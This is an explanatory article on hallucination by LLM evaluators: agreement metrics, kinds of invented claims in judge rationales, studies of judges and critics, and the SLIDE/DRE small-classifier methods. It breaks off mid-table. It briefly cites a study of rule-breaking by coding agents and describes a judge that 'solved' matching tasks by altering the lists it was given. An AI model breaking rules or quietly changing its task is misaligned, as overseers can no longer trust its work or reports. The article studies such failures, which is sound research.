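# Hallucination in language-model evaluators, and whether small task-specific models reduce it

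## How language models are used to score text

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large collection of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Researchers and companies also use LLMs to assess text written by other programs, such as summaries, translations and chatbot replies. The model receives the text with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score. A model used this way is called an LLM evaluator, or LLM judge, and the text it scores is called the candidate.

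Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a text shares with an answer known to be good. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that these counts often miss fluency, coherence and creativity, while human raters are slow and expensive. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) traces the switch to LLM evaluators to two works from 2023: a study of LLM judges on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and G-Eval, which gave GPT-4 explicit criteria and a form to fill in. Across 3,334 papers on text generation, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found LLM evaluators in under 1% of those published before 2023 and 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the 2025 papers, and only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the LLM evaluator against people.

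These evaluators make mistakes, and some researchers call certain mistakes hallucinations, meaning statements or findings in an evaluation that the candidate, the source material or the stated task does not support. One proposed remedy is to guide the large evaluator with a much smaller model trained on labelled examples of one task, or to replace it with the smaller model.

### What goes in and what comes out

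Li and colleagues describe an evaluator as a function with four inputs and up to three outputs:

(result, explanation, feedback) = E(type of evaluation, criteria, candidate, references)

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I adopted a dog on Saturday and she has been hiding under the bed ever since." Reply A is "Give her a few quiet days. Is she coming out to eat?" Reply B is "Saturday is a good day to adopt a dog, and many dogs like a bed."

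In pointwise scoring, the evaluator receives the conversation, one reply and a criterion, such as "How well does the reply fit the conversation, from 1 to 5?" It might give reply A a 5 and, in a separate run, reply B a 2. In pairwise scoring, it receives both replies at once, is asked which fits better, and returns "A", "B" or, where the instructions allow it, "tie". In other set-ups, it assigns a label such as "acceptable" or ranks a longer list of replies. In many set-ups, the evaluator also gives a rationale explaining the score, such as "Reply A responds to the owner's worry and asks a useful question." A third output, feedback, consists of suggestions for improving the reply.

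The evaluator may also receive material to check the candidate against. For a summary, this is the source article. For a question with a known answer, it is a reference, which is a good answer supplied for comparison. References work less well for conversation, because a good reply can differ in meaning from the reference. Reply A would still be good, for example, if the reference were "That's normal, she'll come out when she feels safe".

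Scoring candidates individually and comparing them in pairs can give inconsistent results. Li and colleagues point out that an evaluator can give one candidate a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second in a direct comparison. The order of presentation also matters. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran twelve LLM judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, presenting each pair in both orders. On average, the judges kept their verdict after the swap in only 64.8% of comparisons.

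### Pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting

An LLM acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, when its developers make it predict words across an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters further, using a smaller set of examples with a particular purpose, such as a few thousand replies with human ratings. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged; the user puts instructions, and perhaps a few worked examples, into the input, and the model picks up the pattern from them. This is usually called in-context learning (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*). The typical LLM evaluator is a general chat model that works from a prompt and has been fine-tuned to follow instructions, but usually not on the rating task at hand.

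### Two kinds of small trained model

*What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) defines "small" relative to the model being compared, rather than by a fixed threshold. BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, is small compared with an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which is small compared with GPT-4.

One kind of small trained model is the encoder classifier. An encoder reads a whole text at once and turns it into a list of numbers, which a final layer converts into a score or the probability of a label. For the two replies about the dog, it might output 0.93 and 0.12. The classifier writes no text, so there is no rationale to check. Much of the work with encoders uses descendants of BERT. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a model of 66 million parameters that was trained to reproduce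 BERT's output probabilities and kept 97% of BERT's performance on a standard set of language tasks. *DeBERTa* (2020) improved on the BERT design by giving each word two vectors, one for its content and one for its position.

Small task-specific models start with general pre-training, as larger language models do. They are smaller than a prompted LLM and become evaluators through fine-tuning on labelled judgments. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026), for example, fine-tuned a 210-million-parameter encoder on about a million triplets, each with a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer. A larger language model had labelled every triplet correct or incorrect, and human annotators agreed with 97.5% of its labels in a sample. The fine-tuned classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as correct.

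The other kind is the small generative judge, a smaller version of the models that run chatbots. It produces its verdict as text, so it can also write a rationale. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one for comparison, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers "True" or "False". Other fine-tuned judges are much larger, and are small only compared with the largest commercial systems. The JudgeLM models, for example, have 7 to 33 billion parameters and score answers from 1 to 10.

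A generative judge can explain its verdicts, but it can be trained without explanations. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 19,484 labelled programs, once to output only whether a program was correct and once to produce an explanation as well. The explanations brought no significant benefit, and the paper reports only the simpler version. Encoders and generative judges can also be used together. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which compares judges that detect unsafe answers, recommends an encoder that is cheap to run as a first filter and generative judges for the harder cases.

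### How researchers test an evaluator

The usual test sets the evaluator's output beside human ratings of the same candidates. Suppose that a person and an evaluator each label 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable, with this result:

| | Person: acceptable | Person: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: acceptable | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Evaluator: unacceptable | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

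Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of replies on which the two labels match. Here they match on 75 + 5 of the 100 replies, so accuracy is 80%, but the evaluator found only 5 of the 15 replies that the person rejected. A program that answered "acceptable" every time would have reached 85%.

F1 makes such failures visible. For each label, it combines precision (the share of replies given the label that should have it) and recall (the share of replies that should have the label that were given it) in the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here the F1 is 0.88 for "acceptable" and 0.33 for "unacceptable". Macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels, 0.61, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely in practice. In the data of Mikhailov and colleagues, where people often declared a tie, a baseline that always gives the most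 common human label has an accuracy of 66.0% but a macro-F1 of only 28.3 out of 100. Only one of the twelve LLM judges had a higher accuracy than this baseline, but nine had a higher macro-F1.

Cohen's kappa takes another route and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each at their own usual rate. In the example, both use "acceptable" 85% of the time. By chance they would both choose it for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of replies and both choose "unacceptable" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so p_e is 0.745. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. If each rater had split the replies evenly between the two labels, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025)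 uses a common scale that classes 0.21 to 0.40 as fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

*Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports raw agreement with human raters as high as 79%, but kappas between 0.34 and 0.44. A low kappa can also be misleading, because when one label is very rare, chance agreement approaches 100% and a few disagreements can push kappa to zero or below. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation and slightly below zero on two types that hardly ever occurred.

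For scores on a scale, researchers more often report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The x values are the evaluator's scores, the y values are the human scores, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Spearman's ρ replaces the scores with ranks, so it measures only how closely the evaluator's ordering of the candidates matches the human ordering. If no scores are tied, it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's two ranks and n is the number of candidates. Both coefficients range from −1 to 1.

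Neither correlation requires the scores to match. If people score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the evaluator scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are a perfect 1, even though the evaluator scores every reply one point too high. Han and colleagues designed their test around this weakness. They compared 54 language models with three expert annotators on 1,994 answers. In total, 36 models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, but only 27 of those also agreed with the individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better.

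All of these measures depend on the human standard used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of medical uses, found raw agreement with experts ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies. In one study, the same judge scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. Agreement among several LLM evaluators also cannot replace human judgment. In a study by Mikhailov and colleagues, the five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with the human annotators. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human verdict was different.

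### Right scores with wrong reasons

Suppose the evaluator gives reply A its 5 with the rationale "The reply sensibly suggests a visit to the vet," but reply A mentions no vet. If the human raters also gave it a 5, accuracy, kappa and both correlations all count this as a success, because the rationale enters none of the formulas. Reports of an evaluator's quality often give only measures like these. For example, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) concludes that its judge is reliable because the judge's factuality scores on 100 outputs had a Pearson correlation of 0.884 and a Spearman correlation of 0.855 with human scores. These correlations are good evidence about the scores, but not about any reasons behind them.

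Researchers who checked models' reasons have found that a model can reach the same judgment as an expert for different reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split experts' written explanations into separate points and counted how many each model's reasons matched. One task was to write short advertisements, of up to 100 characters, for a game named Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both picked the response that the expert preferred. The reasons from o3 matched three of the expert's four points, including the broken character limit and the missing product name. The reasons from o3-mini concerned formatting and emoji and matched none of the expert's points. Across the whole collection, the best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons.

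Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often a correct verdict comes with a rationale that misses the real grounds for it, by checking each rationale against a reference. On one set of human preferences, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly equal accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%), but the rationale failed this check in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The rate for Gemini-3-Pro was 5.6%, which is probably too low because that model also wrote the reference rationales and carried out the check.

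Neither study counts hallucinations. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge rightly prefers the kinder of two replies but gives its bulleted list as the reason. The reply does have a bulleted list, so the reason is true but irrelevant, whereas the invented vet is false. A count of mismatches with human reasons includes both errors without distinguishing them.

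A rationale can also be persuasive when the verdict is wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people rationales without the responses being judged and asked which verdict each one supported. When the judge had been wrong by the human standard, readers inferred its wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from 2%. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of LLM judges on students' mathematics, describes cases of the opposite failure, in which the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too high a score.

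Checking reasons is harder than checking scores, partly because people disagree about reasons too. For *CulturalRiddles* (2026), human annotators scored models' answers to riddles and sorted the errors into 13 types, one of them "hallucinated". They agreed much more on the scores than on the error types, for which kappa was 0.41 or 0.31 depending on how the researchers treated near misses. Among other difficulties, the annotators had trouble distinguishing hallucinations from answers that were merely the wrong item from the right category.

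## What hallucination means when a model gives a score

In most writing about language models, a hallucination is an invented fact in a model's output, such as a patient's age in a summary of a medical record that contains no age. LLM evaluators often check for such inventions, but they can also produce unsupported statements and findings of their own, which are evaluator hallucinations. For example, an evaluator hallucinates if it reports an invented age in a summary that mentions no age, whereas overlooking an invented age only means that it missed another model's hallucination.

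### Four forms of evaluator hallucination

The conversation about the dog hiding under the bed illustrates the main forms. Reply A recommended a few quiet days and asked whether the dog was eating, while reply B said that Saturday is a good day to adopt a dog. For the third form in the table, the candidate is "The owner adopted a two-year-old dog," a summary of the owner's message.

| Form | What the evaluator writes | What is wrong |
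|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing the candidate | "Reply A recommends a visit to the vet." | Reply A mentions no vet. |
| Inventing a flaw | "Reply A should not ask about food, because the owner already said that the dog is eating." | The owner wrote nothing about food. |
| Inventing support for a claim | "The owner's message confirms the dog's age." | The message gives no age. |
| Changing the task | "The owner wants to know the best day to adopt a dog, and only reply B answers." | The owner did not ask this. |

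One sentence can contain more than one of these forms of hallucination. "Reply A wrongly recommends a visit to the vet" both misdescribes the reply and invents a flaw. In the complaint about food, the evaluator describes reply A correctly but gets the owner's message wrong. A changed task can be hard to spot from the rationale alone, because every remark about the replies may be true. For example, reply B does discuss which day to adopt a dog.

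An unsupported statement may also be true. The dog may well be two years old, but nothing the evaluator received shows it. An evaluator may still reasonably use some general knowledge. Most people would accept "Newly adopted dogs often hide" in a rationale even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, because judging advice about dogs takes some knowledge of dogs. What counts as support therefore depends partly on what the task allows.

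### Errors that are not hallucinations

A judge with position bias favours the answer in a particular place, such as the first, whatever the answers contain. It can do this without making any false statement. A stable verdict does not rule out hallucination either, because a judge that invented the same flaw every time would look perfectly stable. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLM judges pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted error, and presented each pair in both orders. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of the items. That verdict was right on 61.0% of all items and wrong on 19.9%.

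Prompt wording is another source of error. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, small changes in wording can alter how strictly a judge grades and how good its rationales are. In medical education, a judge named ExaminerGPT marked leniently until its instructions told it to be stricter. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* describes a design that separates these effects. It runs six judges on German clinical texts with four prompt set-ups, and measures agreement with experts separately from sensitivity to answer order and to the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run.

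Any of these problems can lead to a hallucination. If a judge chooses reply B because of the order in which the replies were presented, and then has to explain its choice, it may invent a flaw in reply A. The bias causes the wrong verdict, and the invented flaw is a separate error in the rationale.

Judges can miss real errors as well as invent false ones, and a judge that does well overall can still be bad at finding particular kinds of error. Li and colleagues tested seven judges on a difficult set of 139 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 76.3%. On the 30 pairs in which the flawed answer left out an essential condition, it chose the complete answer only 36.7% of the time, although with so few pairs the 95% interval is wide, from 23% to 52%. GPT-4o-mini was the least accurate judge overall, at 51.1%, but scored 51.7% on the same 30 pairs. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge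 in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) argues that judges may also miss errors because they come from the same model family as the model that wrote the answer and share its gaps in knowledge.

A single sentence can make the difference between a miss and a hallucination. An evaluator that doesn't mention the invented age in a medical summary has missed an error. If it also states that the record supports every detail in the summary, it has hallucinated too, because the record doesn't support that age.

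### Whether a bare score can be a hallucination

Many evaluators return only a number. Suppose one gives reply A a 2 for how well it fits the conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score may be inaccurate, but it contains no claim that a reader could check against the reply. A reader can find fault with it only by comparing it with other judgments, such as human ratings or the same evaluator's other verdicts.

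*TrustJudge*, a study of contradictions in LLM judgments, finds that judges give scores that clash with their own direct comparisons. They also produce loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If quality can be ranked at all, at least one verdict in the loop must be wrong, but the loop does not show which. *TrustJudge* attributes these contradictions to coarse scales, which lose information about differences in quality, and to ambiguous ties. Under either explanation, a judge can contradict itself without inventing anything about a response.

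The case for calling a score a hallucination is stronger when the instructions give each score a definite meaning. If a 1 means "the reply contradicts something the owner wrote", then giving reply A a 1 amounts to a false claim about that reply. Labelling a sentence in a summary "unsupported" when the source plainly supports it is also a false claim. Anyone with the source can check the label, even if the model gives no rationale.

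If every false label is a hallucination, as in this wider reading, the word means little more than "error", which accuracy already measures. The narrower reading covers only written statements. Because an encoder classifier writes nothing, replacing a large evaluator with one would then eliminate hallucination by definition, even if the verdicts became worse. It makes sense to count false statements and false labels separately. A vague score that differs from the human one is better described as a disagreement and belongs in neither count.

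### Evidence from healthcare

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, which covers 134 studies, lists "evaluation hallucination" among the ways LLM judges fail. It describes judges that misdescribe responses, invent flaws or change the definition of the task. It describes a particular case only for the changed task and gives no rate for any of the three. Under the same heading, it reports that judges are unreliable at detecting hallucinations in clinical summaries, which is a failure to find real errors. The review is good evidence that researchers have noticed the problem, but it does not show how common it is.

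In the case of the changed task, LaaJ-alpha, a prototype judge that used GPT-4o, had to solve matching problems and "solved" some by altering them. The review takes this case from a 2024 study by Curran, Neehal and colleagues, *Examining Trustworthiness of LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in a Clinical Trial Design Benchmark*.

*CTBench* (2024), a benchmark for clinical trial design, includes such a matching problem. A language model reads a description of a trial and proposes baseline features, which are participant characteristics recorded at the start, such as age and blood pressure. GPT-4o then compares these candidate features with the reference features that the real trial reported. It returns the matched pairs and the unmatched features from each list. The prompt in *CTBench LLM promt*, a student notebook from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, adds that each reference feature may match only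 one candidate feature and instructs the evaluator to leave out explanations.

The notebook then turns the lists into scores:

precision = matched pairs / (matched pairs + unmatched candidate features)

recall = matched pairs / (matched pairs + unmatched reference features)

Suppose the reference list contains age, sex, body mass index and smoking status, and the candidate list contains age, gender, weight and blood pressure. A careful evaluator might match age with age and sex with gender, leaving two features unmatched in each list. Precision and recall are both 2/4, so F1 is 0.50. If the evaluator drops smoking status from its output, recall rises to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57. If it instead adds blood pressure to the reference list and matches it with the candidate's blood pressure, precision becomes 3/4, recall 3/5 and F1 0.67. The candidate list is the same in all three cases. Even without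 a written rationale, a reader can find the dropped or added feature by comparing the evaluator's output with the original lists.

Another file of student code from RPI counts changes of this kind as hallucinations. An addition is a feature in the evaluator's output that is missing from the original lists, a removal is an original feature that is missing from the output, and a "multi-match" is a feature that appears more often in the output than in the original list. The counts are easy to compute and need no human judgment, but they depend on exact wording. If the evaluator only adds a hyphen, returning "body-mass index" for "body mass index", the code counts both an addition and a removal.

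A comparison with human matches would separate these errors less clearly. For *CTBench*, clinical experts checked GPT-4o's accuracy by doing the matching themselves from the same information. An evaluator could differ from the experts because it added a feature to the list, or because it accepted weight as a match for body mass index. Only the added feature is a hallucination. *CTBench* also describes a simpler method, which measures the similarity between features and pairs them until no remaining pair exceeds a recommended threshold of 0.7. This method can pair the wrong features, but it cannot add one, because it only chooses from the lists.

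### Right verdicts that miss the planted error

Li and colleagues come closer to measuring hallucination in written rationales, because they know in advance what is wrong with each flawed answer. They started from questions with known answers in medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded the correct answers into short explanations where necessary, and wrote a flawed version of each with one planted error. There were 2,092 pairs, divided equally among four types of error:

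- a fabricated fact, such as an invented statistic
- a reversed logical relationship, such as swapping cause and effect
- an overclaim, in which a qualified statement becomes absolute
- an omission of an essential condition.

GPT-4o also rated how subtle each error was, and the researchers had it try again, up to three times, when the rating was below 4 out of 5. The judges then received the question and both answers, and returned a verdict with a rationale of two to four sentences. In the prompt, the researchers asked only which answer was better overall, without mentioning a planted error.

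When a judge chose the right answer, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the judge's rationale. It received the question, both answers and the type of error, and accepted only rationales that identified the specific error. Suppose Answer A correctly recommends a drug for adults with normal kidney function, and Answer B omits the requirement of normal kidney function. The rationale "Answer B ignores kidney function" would pass, but "Answer A is more accurate" would fail because it doesn't identify the omission.

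Sonnet 4.6 checked the rationales for 100 correct verdicts from each of the seven judges, accepting 622 of the 700 and rejecting 78. A human annotator reviewed all 78 rejections and disagreed with 10, leaving 68 correct verdicts (9.7%) whose rationale did not identify the planted error. The annotator also reviewed 42 accepted rationales and agreed with every acceptance. This is a useful check, but there was only one annotator, who could see the model's decision before making their own.

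The failures were more common on harder pairs. Li and colleagues selected the 245 pairs on which at least one judge had chosen the wrong answer, and multiplied two proportions:

share right with a supporting rationale = share of verdicts that are right × share of right verdicts whose rationale passes

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 89.7% of the pairs, and 85.7% of the rationales behind its right verdicts passed, so 76.9% of all its verdicts were both right and properly explained. On about 13% of the pairs, it was right without identifying the error. For GPT-4o-mini, 75.0% of the rationales behind right verdicts passed, but it was right so seldom that only 20.3% of all its verdicts were both right and properly explained. The shares of passing rationales come from few cases and are very uncertain. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimate is 44.4%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 78%. The paper treats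 this part of its results as exploratory.

These figures count correct verdicts given without the right reason, and only some of these are hallucinations. In the drug example, "Answer A is more accurate" fails the check because it is vague. "Answer B gives the wrong dose" also fails, and it is an invented flaw if answer B gives no dose. The check puts both rationales in the same category. It could also reject a rationale for pointing out a different real weakness in the flawed answer.

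The check misses some hallucinations. "Answer B ignores kidney function and gives the wrong dose" would pass because it identifies the planted error, even if the complaint about the dose is invented. The researchers also left out the rationales behind wrong verdicts. This is a serious gap because a judge that prefers the flawed answer has to give a reason against the correct one. The 9.7% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often these judges hallucinate.

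### Invented bugs in code reviews

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier study that looked directly for invented flaws. It describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique computer code. People inserted bugs into code so that the researchers would know what a good critique should find. Human raters assessed whether a critique identified the known bug and whether it reported problems that were not real.

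CriticGPT caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the model's critiques also contained hallucinated bugs, which could mislead a person who relied on them. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer hallucinated ones.

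The study also found a trade-off between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones. The researchers could make the model report more or fewer problems by changing how they selected among possible critiques, and longer lists contained more of both kinds of bug. An evaluator can therefore hallucinate less simply by criticising less, so a fall in invented flaws is hard to interpret without a count of the real flaws the evaluator still finds.

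CriticGPT's task differs from ordinary scoring because it looks for faults and writes a critique. Code is also easier to check than conversation, since a reviewer can often run a program to see whether a reported bug is real but has no such test for a complaint that a reply sounds cold.

### Why hallucinations are hard to count

When a judge checks medical notes, the number of hallucinations it counts can depend on its instructions. Suppose a patient describes pain when urinating, a test shows bacteria in the urine, and the note records a urinary tract infection. Nobody stated that diagnosis in the consultation, but a clinician would consider it a reasonable inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on evaluating clinical notes, argues that a judge will flag many such inferences as hallucinations if it is told to treat every claim without a direct source as invented. The note-writing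 system's reported error rate will then be too high.

It is less clear whether the judge itself hallucinated, because that depends on its instructions. If it was told to flag everything that nobody said aloud, it did so correctly and the instructions are at fault. If it was told to flag only what a clinician could not conclude from the consultation, it invented a flaw. A prompt that asks only for "hallucinations" could mean either, so two careful annotators could count different numbers of hallucinations in the same evaluation. Better instructions may not be enough. *Beyond Literal Summarization* adds that a judge also needs medical knowledge that a language model may not reliably have, such as which drug names are equivalent.

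Human labels can also be wrong. In the OpenAI study, the critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as "flawless", and most of those tasks did not involve code. If researchers had treated the human ratings as correct, they would have counted each of these real errors as invented by the critic. Before counting a reported flaw as invented, someone has to recheck the candidate, preferably with more time or better tools than the first rater had.

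Planting errors avoids part of this problem because researchers know where at least one error is. There may be others, since the model that expands a correct answer into an explanation can make mistakes too. Results also depend on the source of the planted errors. When Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write flawed answers to 200 of the same questions, the judges did worse throughout, and their accuracy on fabricated facts fell by 22 to 40 points. Yet automatic ratings of subtlety were nearly the same for both sets. The judges' ranking changed little for most types of error, so such tests are better for comparing judges than for estimating how often a judge will fail in ordinary use.

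Even an accurate rationale may not describe what produced the score. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it does. For example, a judge may correctly point out that reply B ignores the owner's worry, when it would have rejected reply B anyway for being in second place. Tests of answer order give some evidence of this. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4o changed its verdict in about 13% of comparisons. If a judge explains both verdicts by the quality of the answers, at least one explanation leaves out what changed the verdict.

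One way to test faithfulness is to change what the rationale mentions. If an evaluator gives reply A a 2 because it "recommends an unnecessary visit to the vet", researchers can tell the evaluator that the reply mentions no vet and ask for a new score. A more controlled version removes a real flaw that the rationale mentions from the candidate, then scores the candidate again. If the score stays the same, the flaw probably had little influence on it. None of the measurements described above includes such a test. They can show that a rationale is false or misses the main error, but not that the false statement caused a bad score. A method that makes the rationales more accurate may leave the scores unchanged.

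### What a study must measure

To show that a method reduces hallucination, researchers need to run the evaluator with and without it on the same candidates, split each rationale into separate statements, and compare each statement with the candidate, the source material and the instructions. Checkers should not know which version wrote the rationale, and more than one person should check at least a sample. Rationales behind wrong verdicts need checking as much as those behind right ones.

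Some of the candidates should have no known flaw. In Li and colleagues' test, one answer in every pair has a planted error, so the evaluator always has something real to criticise. Scoring a good answer on its own tests more directly whether the evaluator will invent a problem.

The number of hallucinations also depends on how many statements the evaluator makes. Suppose an evaluator makes 400 statements about 100 candidates, 40 of them unsupported, and finds 60 of 80 planted errors. With a new method, it makes 100 statements, 10 of them unsupported, and finds 20 of the errors. The number of hallucinations has fallen by three quarters, but the rate is still 10%, and the evaluator now misses 60 errors instead of 20. A study that reported only the fall from 40 to 10 would make the method look much better than it is.

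Agreement with human ratings does not take rationales into account, so it cannot replace these counts. SLIDE and DRE, the best-known proposals for guiding a large evaluator with a small trained model, report this agreement but do not count hallucinations. If a small classifier replaces the large evaluator and writes no rationale, there are no statements to count. The fair comparison is then between the two systems' labels, on a task where each label has a definite meaning and someone can check it against the text.

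## The case for guiding a large evaluator with a small trained classifier

In *SLIDE*, one of the best-known proposals for combining a large evaluator with a small trained model, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that the two make different mistakes when they score chatbot replies. In their view, a prompted LLM is good at recognising bad replies but also rejects many good ones, while a small model trained on labelled conversations accepts a wider variety of good replies. A combination should therefore score replies better than either model alone.

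In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a method that also shows the LLM the small model's output. They present it as a way to reduce hallucination, arguing that broad pre-training leaves an LLM with too little knowledge of the task. The assumed cause in the 2024 paper is instead bias in LLMs' commonsense reasoning. SuperContext, Fusion-Eval and a method based on abstract meaning representation (a graph of a sentence's meaning) also put other models' output into an LLM's prompt.

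### Varied good replies and misleading bad ones

SLIDE and DRE both address the one-to-many problem, which is that one conversation allows many good replies that differ in meaning. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, give the example "I like dancing and swimming, what about you?" Both "I paint in my free time" and "I do not have time for hobbies right now" are good answers. If one is the reference, a measure that counts shared words will give the other a low score. BLEU-2, which counts shared pairs of words, separated good replies from randomly chosen ones with 58% accuracy when it had one reference and 69% when it had several, compared with 50% for guessing.

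Sai and colleagues built a dataset, DailyDialog++, to train and test better measures. Annotators wrote five good replies for each of 19,071 everyday conversations. For 11,429 of the conversations, they also wrote five adversarial negative replies, which used words from the conversation, or closely related words, but made no sense as replies. Two other people checked each reply and rewrote or removed any that were borderline.

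In one conversation, a speaker boasts that doing 30 push-ups a minute is "a piece of cake". "Start your timer, here we go" is a good reply, and "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" is an adversarial one. Reply B in the conversation about the dog hiding under the bed is adversarial in the same way. It mentions Saturday, adoption and a bed but ignores the owner's worry.

Small models need to be trained on adversarial replies before they can reject them reliably. Sai and colleagues fine-tuned DEB, a 110-million-parameter model based on BERT that they had already trained on Reddit conversations. When the fine-tuning data contained only random bad replies, DEB separated good replies from random ones with 88.29% accuracy, but from adversarial ones with only 66.75%. Fine-tuning on both kinds of bad reply raised its accuracy on the adversarial test to 92.65%. Adding just 500 adversarial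 replies to the fine-tuning data, about 1% of those available, raised the share of adversarial replies that DEB recognised from 45.6% to 70.85%.

### How the small model learns

The small model in SLIDE and DRE is DistilBERT, the 66-million-parameter version of BERT. It turns the conversation and each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Training then moves good replies closer to the conversation and adversarial replies further away, a technique called contrastive learning. For each conversation with one good and one adversarial reply, the model's error, or loss, is:

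loss = max(distance to good reply − distance to adversarial reply + margin, 0)

The margin is 0.5. Suppose that early in training, reply A is 0.3 away from the owner's message and reply B is 0.4 away. The loss is 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.4. It falls to zero only when reply B is at least 0.5 further away than reply A.

The model also splits each reply's embedding into two parts. The "robust" part should hold the information that determines whether the reply fits, and the "non-robust" part should hold everything else, which might mislead the classifier. Further penalties push apart the robust and non-robust parts of each reply, as well as the robust parts of good and adversarial replies. Each penalty has the form max(margin − distance, 0)², so it is zero once the distance between the two parts reaches the margin. A final layer learns to sort the parts into three classes: robust parts of good replies,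 robust parts of adversarial replies, and all non-robust parts.

Ideally, the word "bed" in reply B would affect only the non-robust part, because it makes the reply look relevant when it is not. The training encourages this split but does not specify which features belong in which part. Zhao and colleagues report that splitting the embeddings raised the classifier's accuracy on DailyDialog++ only slightly, from 87% to 88.19%.

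### From distance and probability to a score

The trained model produces two numbers for a new reply. One is d, the distance between the conversation and the robust part of the reply, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1:

s_d = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

Here d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest distances among all the examples. The other number, s_p, is the classifier's probability that the reply is good. The small model's score combines them:

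small-model score = 1 − s_d + s_p

Suppose reply A has s_d = 0.2 and s_p = 0.9. Its score is 1 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.7, on a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 0.5 or more counts as good.

The formula works only if d is a distance. The 2024 paper calls d a cosine similarity, but then the replies closest to the conversation would lose the most points. The 2025 paper corrects this to cosine distance. Rescaling makes a reply's score depend on the other replies in the set. If distances run from 0.1 to 1.1, a reply at 0.3 has an s_d of 0.2. If the largest distance is 0.6 instead, the same reply has an s_d of 0.4 and scores 0.2 points lower.

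### Do the two kinds of model make different mistakes?

The main evidence for combining the models is a classification test on DailyDialog++, in which the small model and several LLMs labelled replies as good or adversarial. The table gives the percentage of each kind that each model labelled correctly. The Claude 3 result comes from the 2025 paper.

| Evaluator | Good replies | Adversarial replies | Overall |
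|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.36 | 91.01 | 75.18 |
| Gemini | 80.62 | 95.13 | 87.86 |
| Claude 3 | 80.77 | 96.05 | 88.41 |
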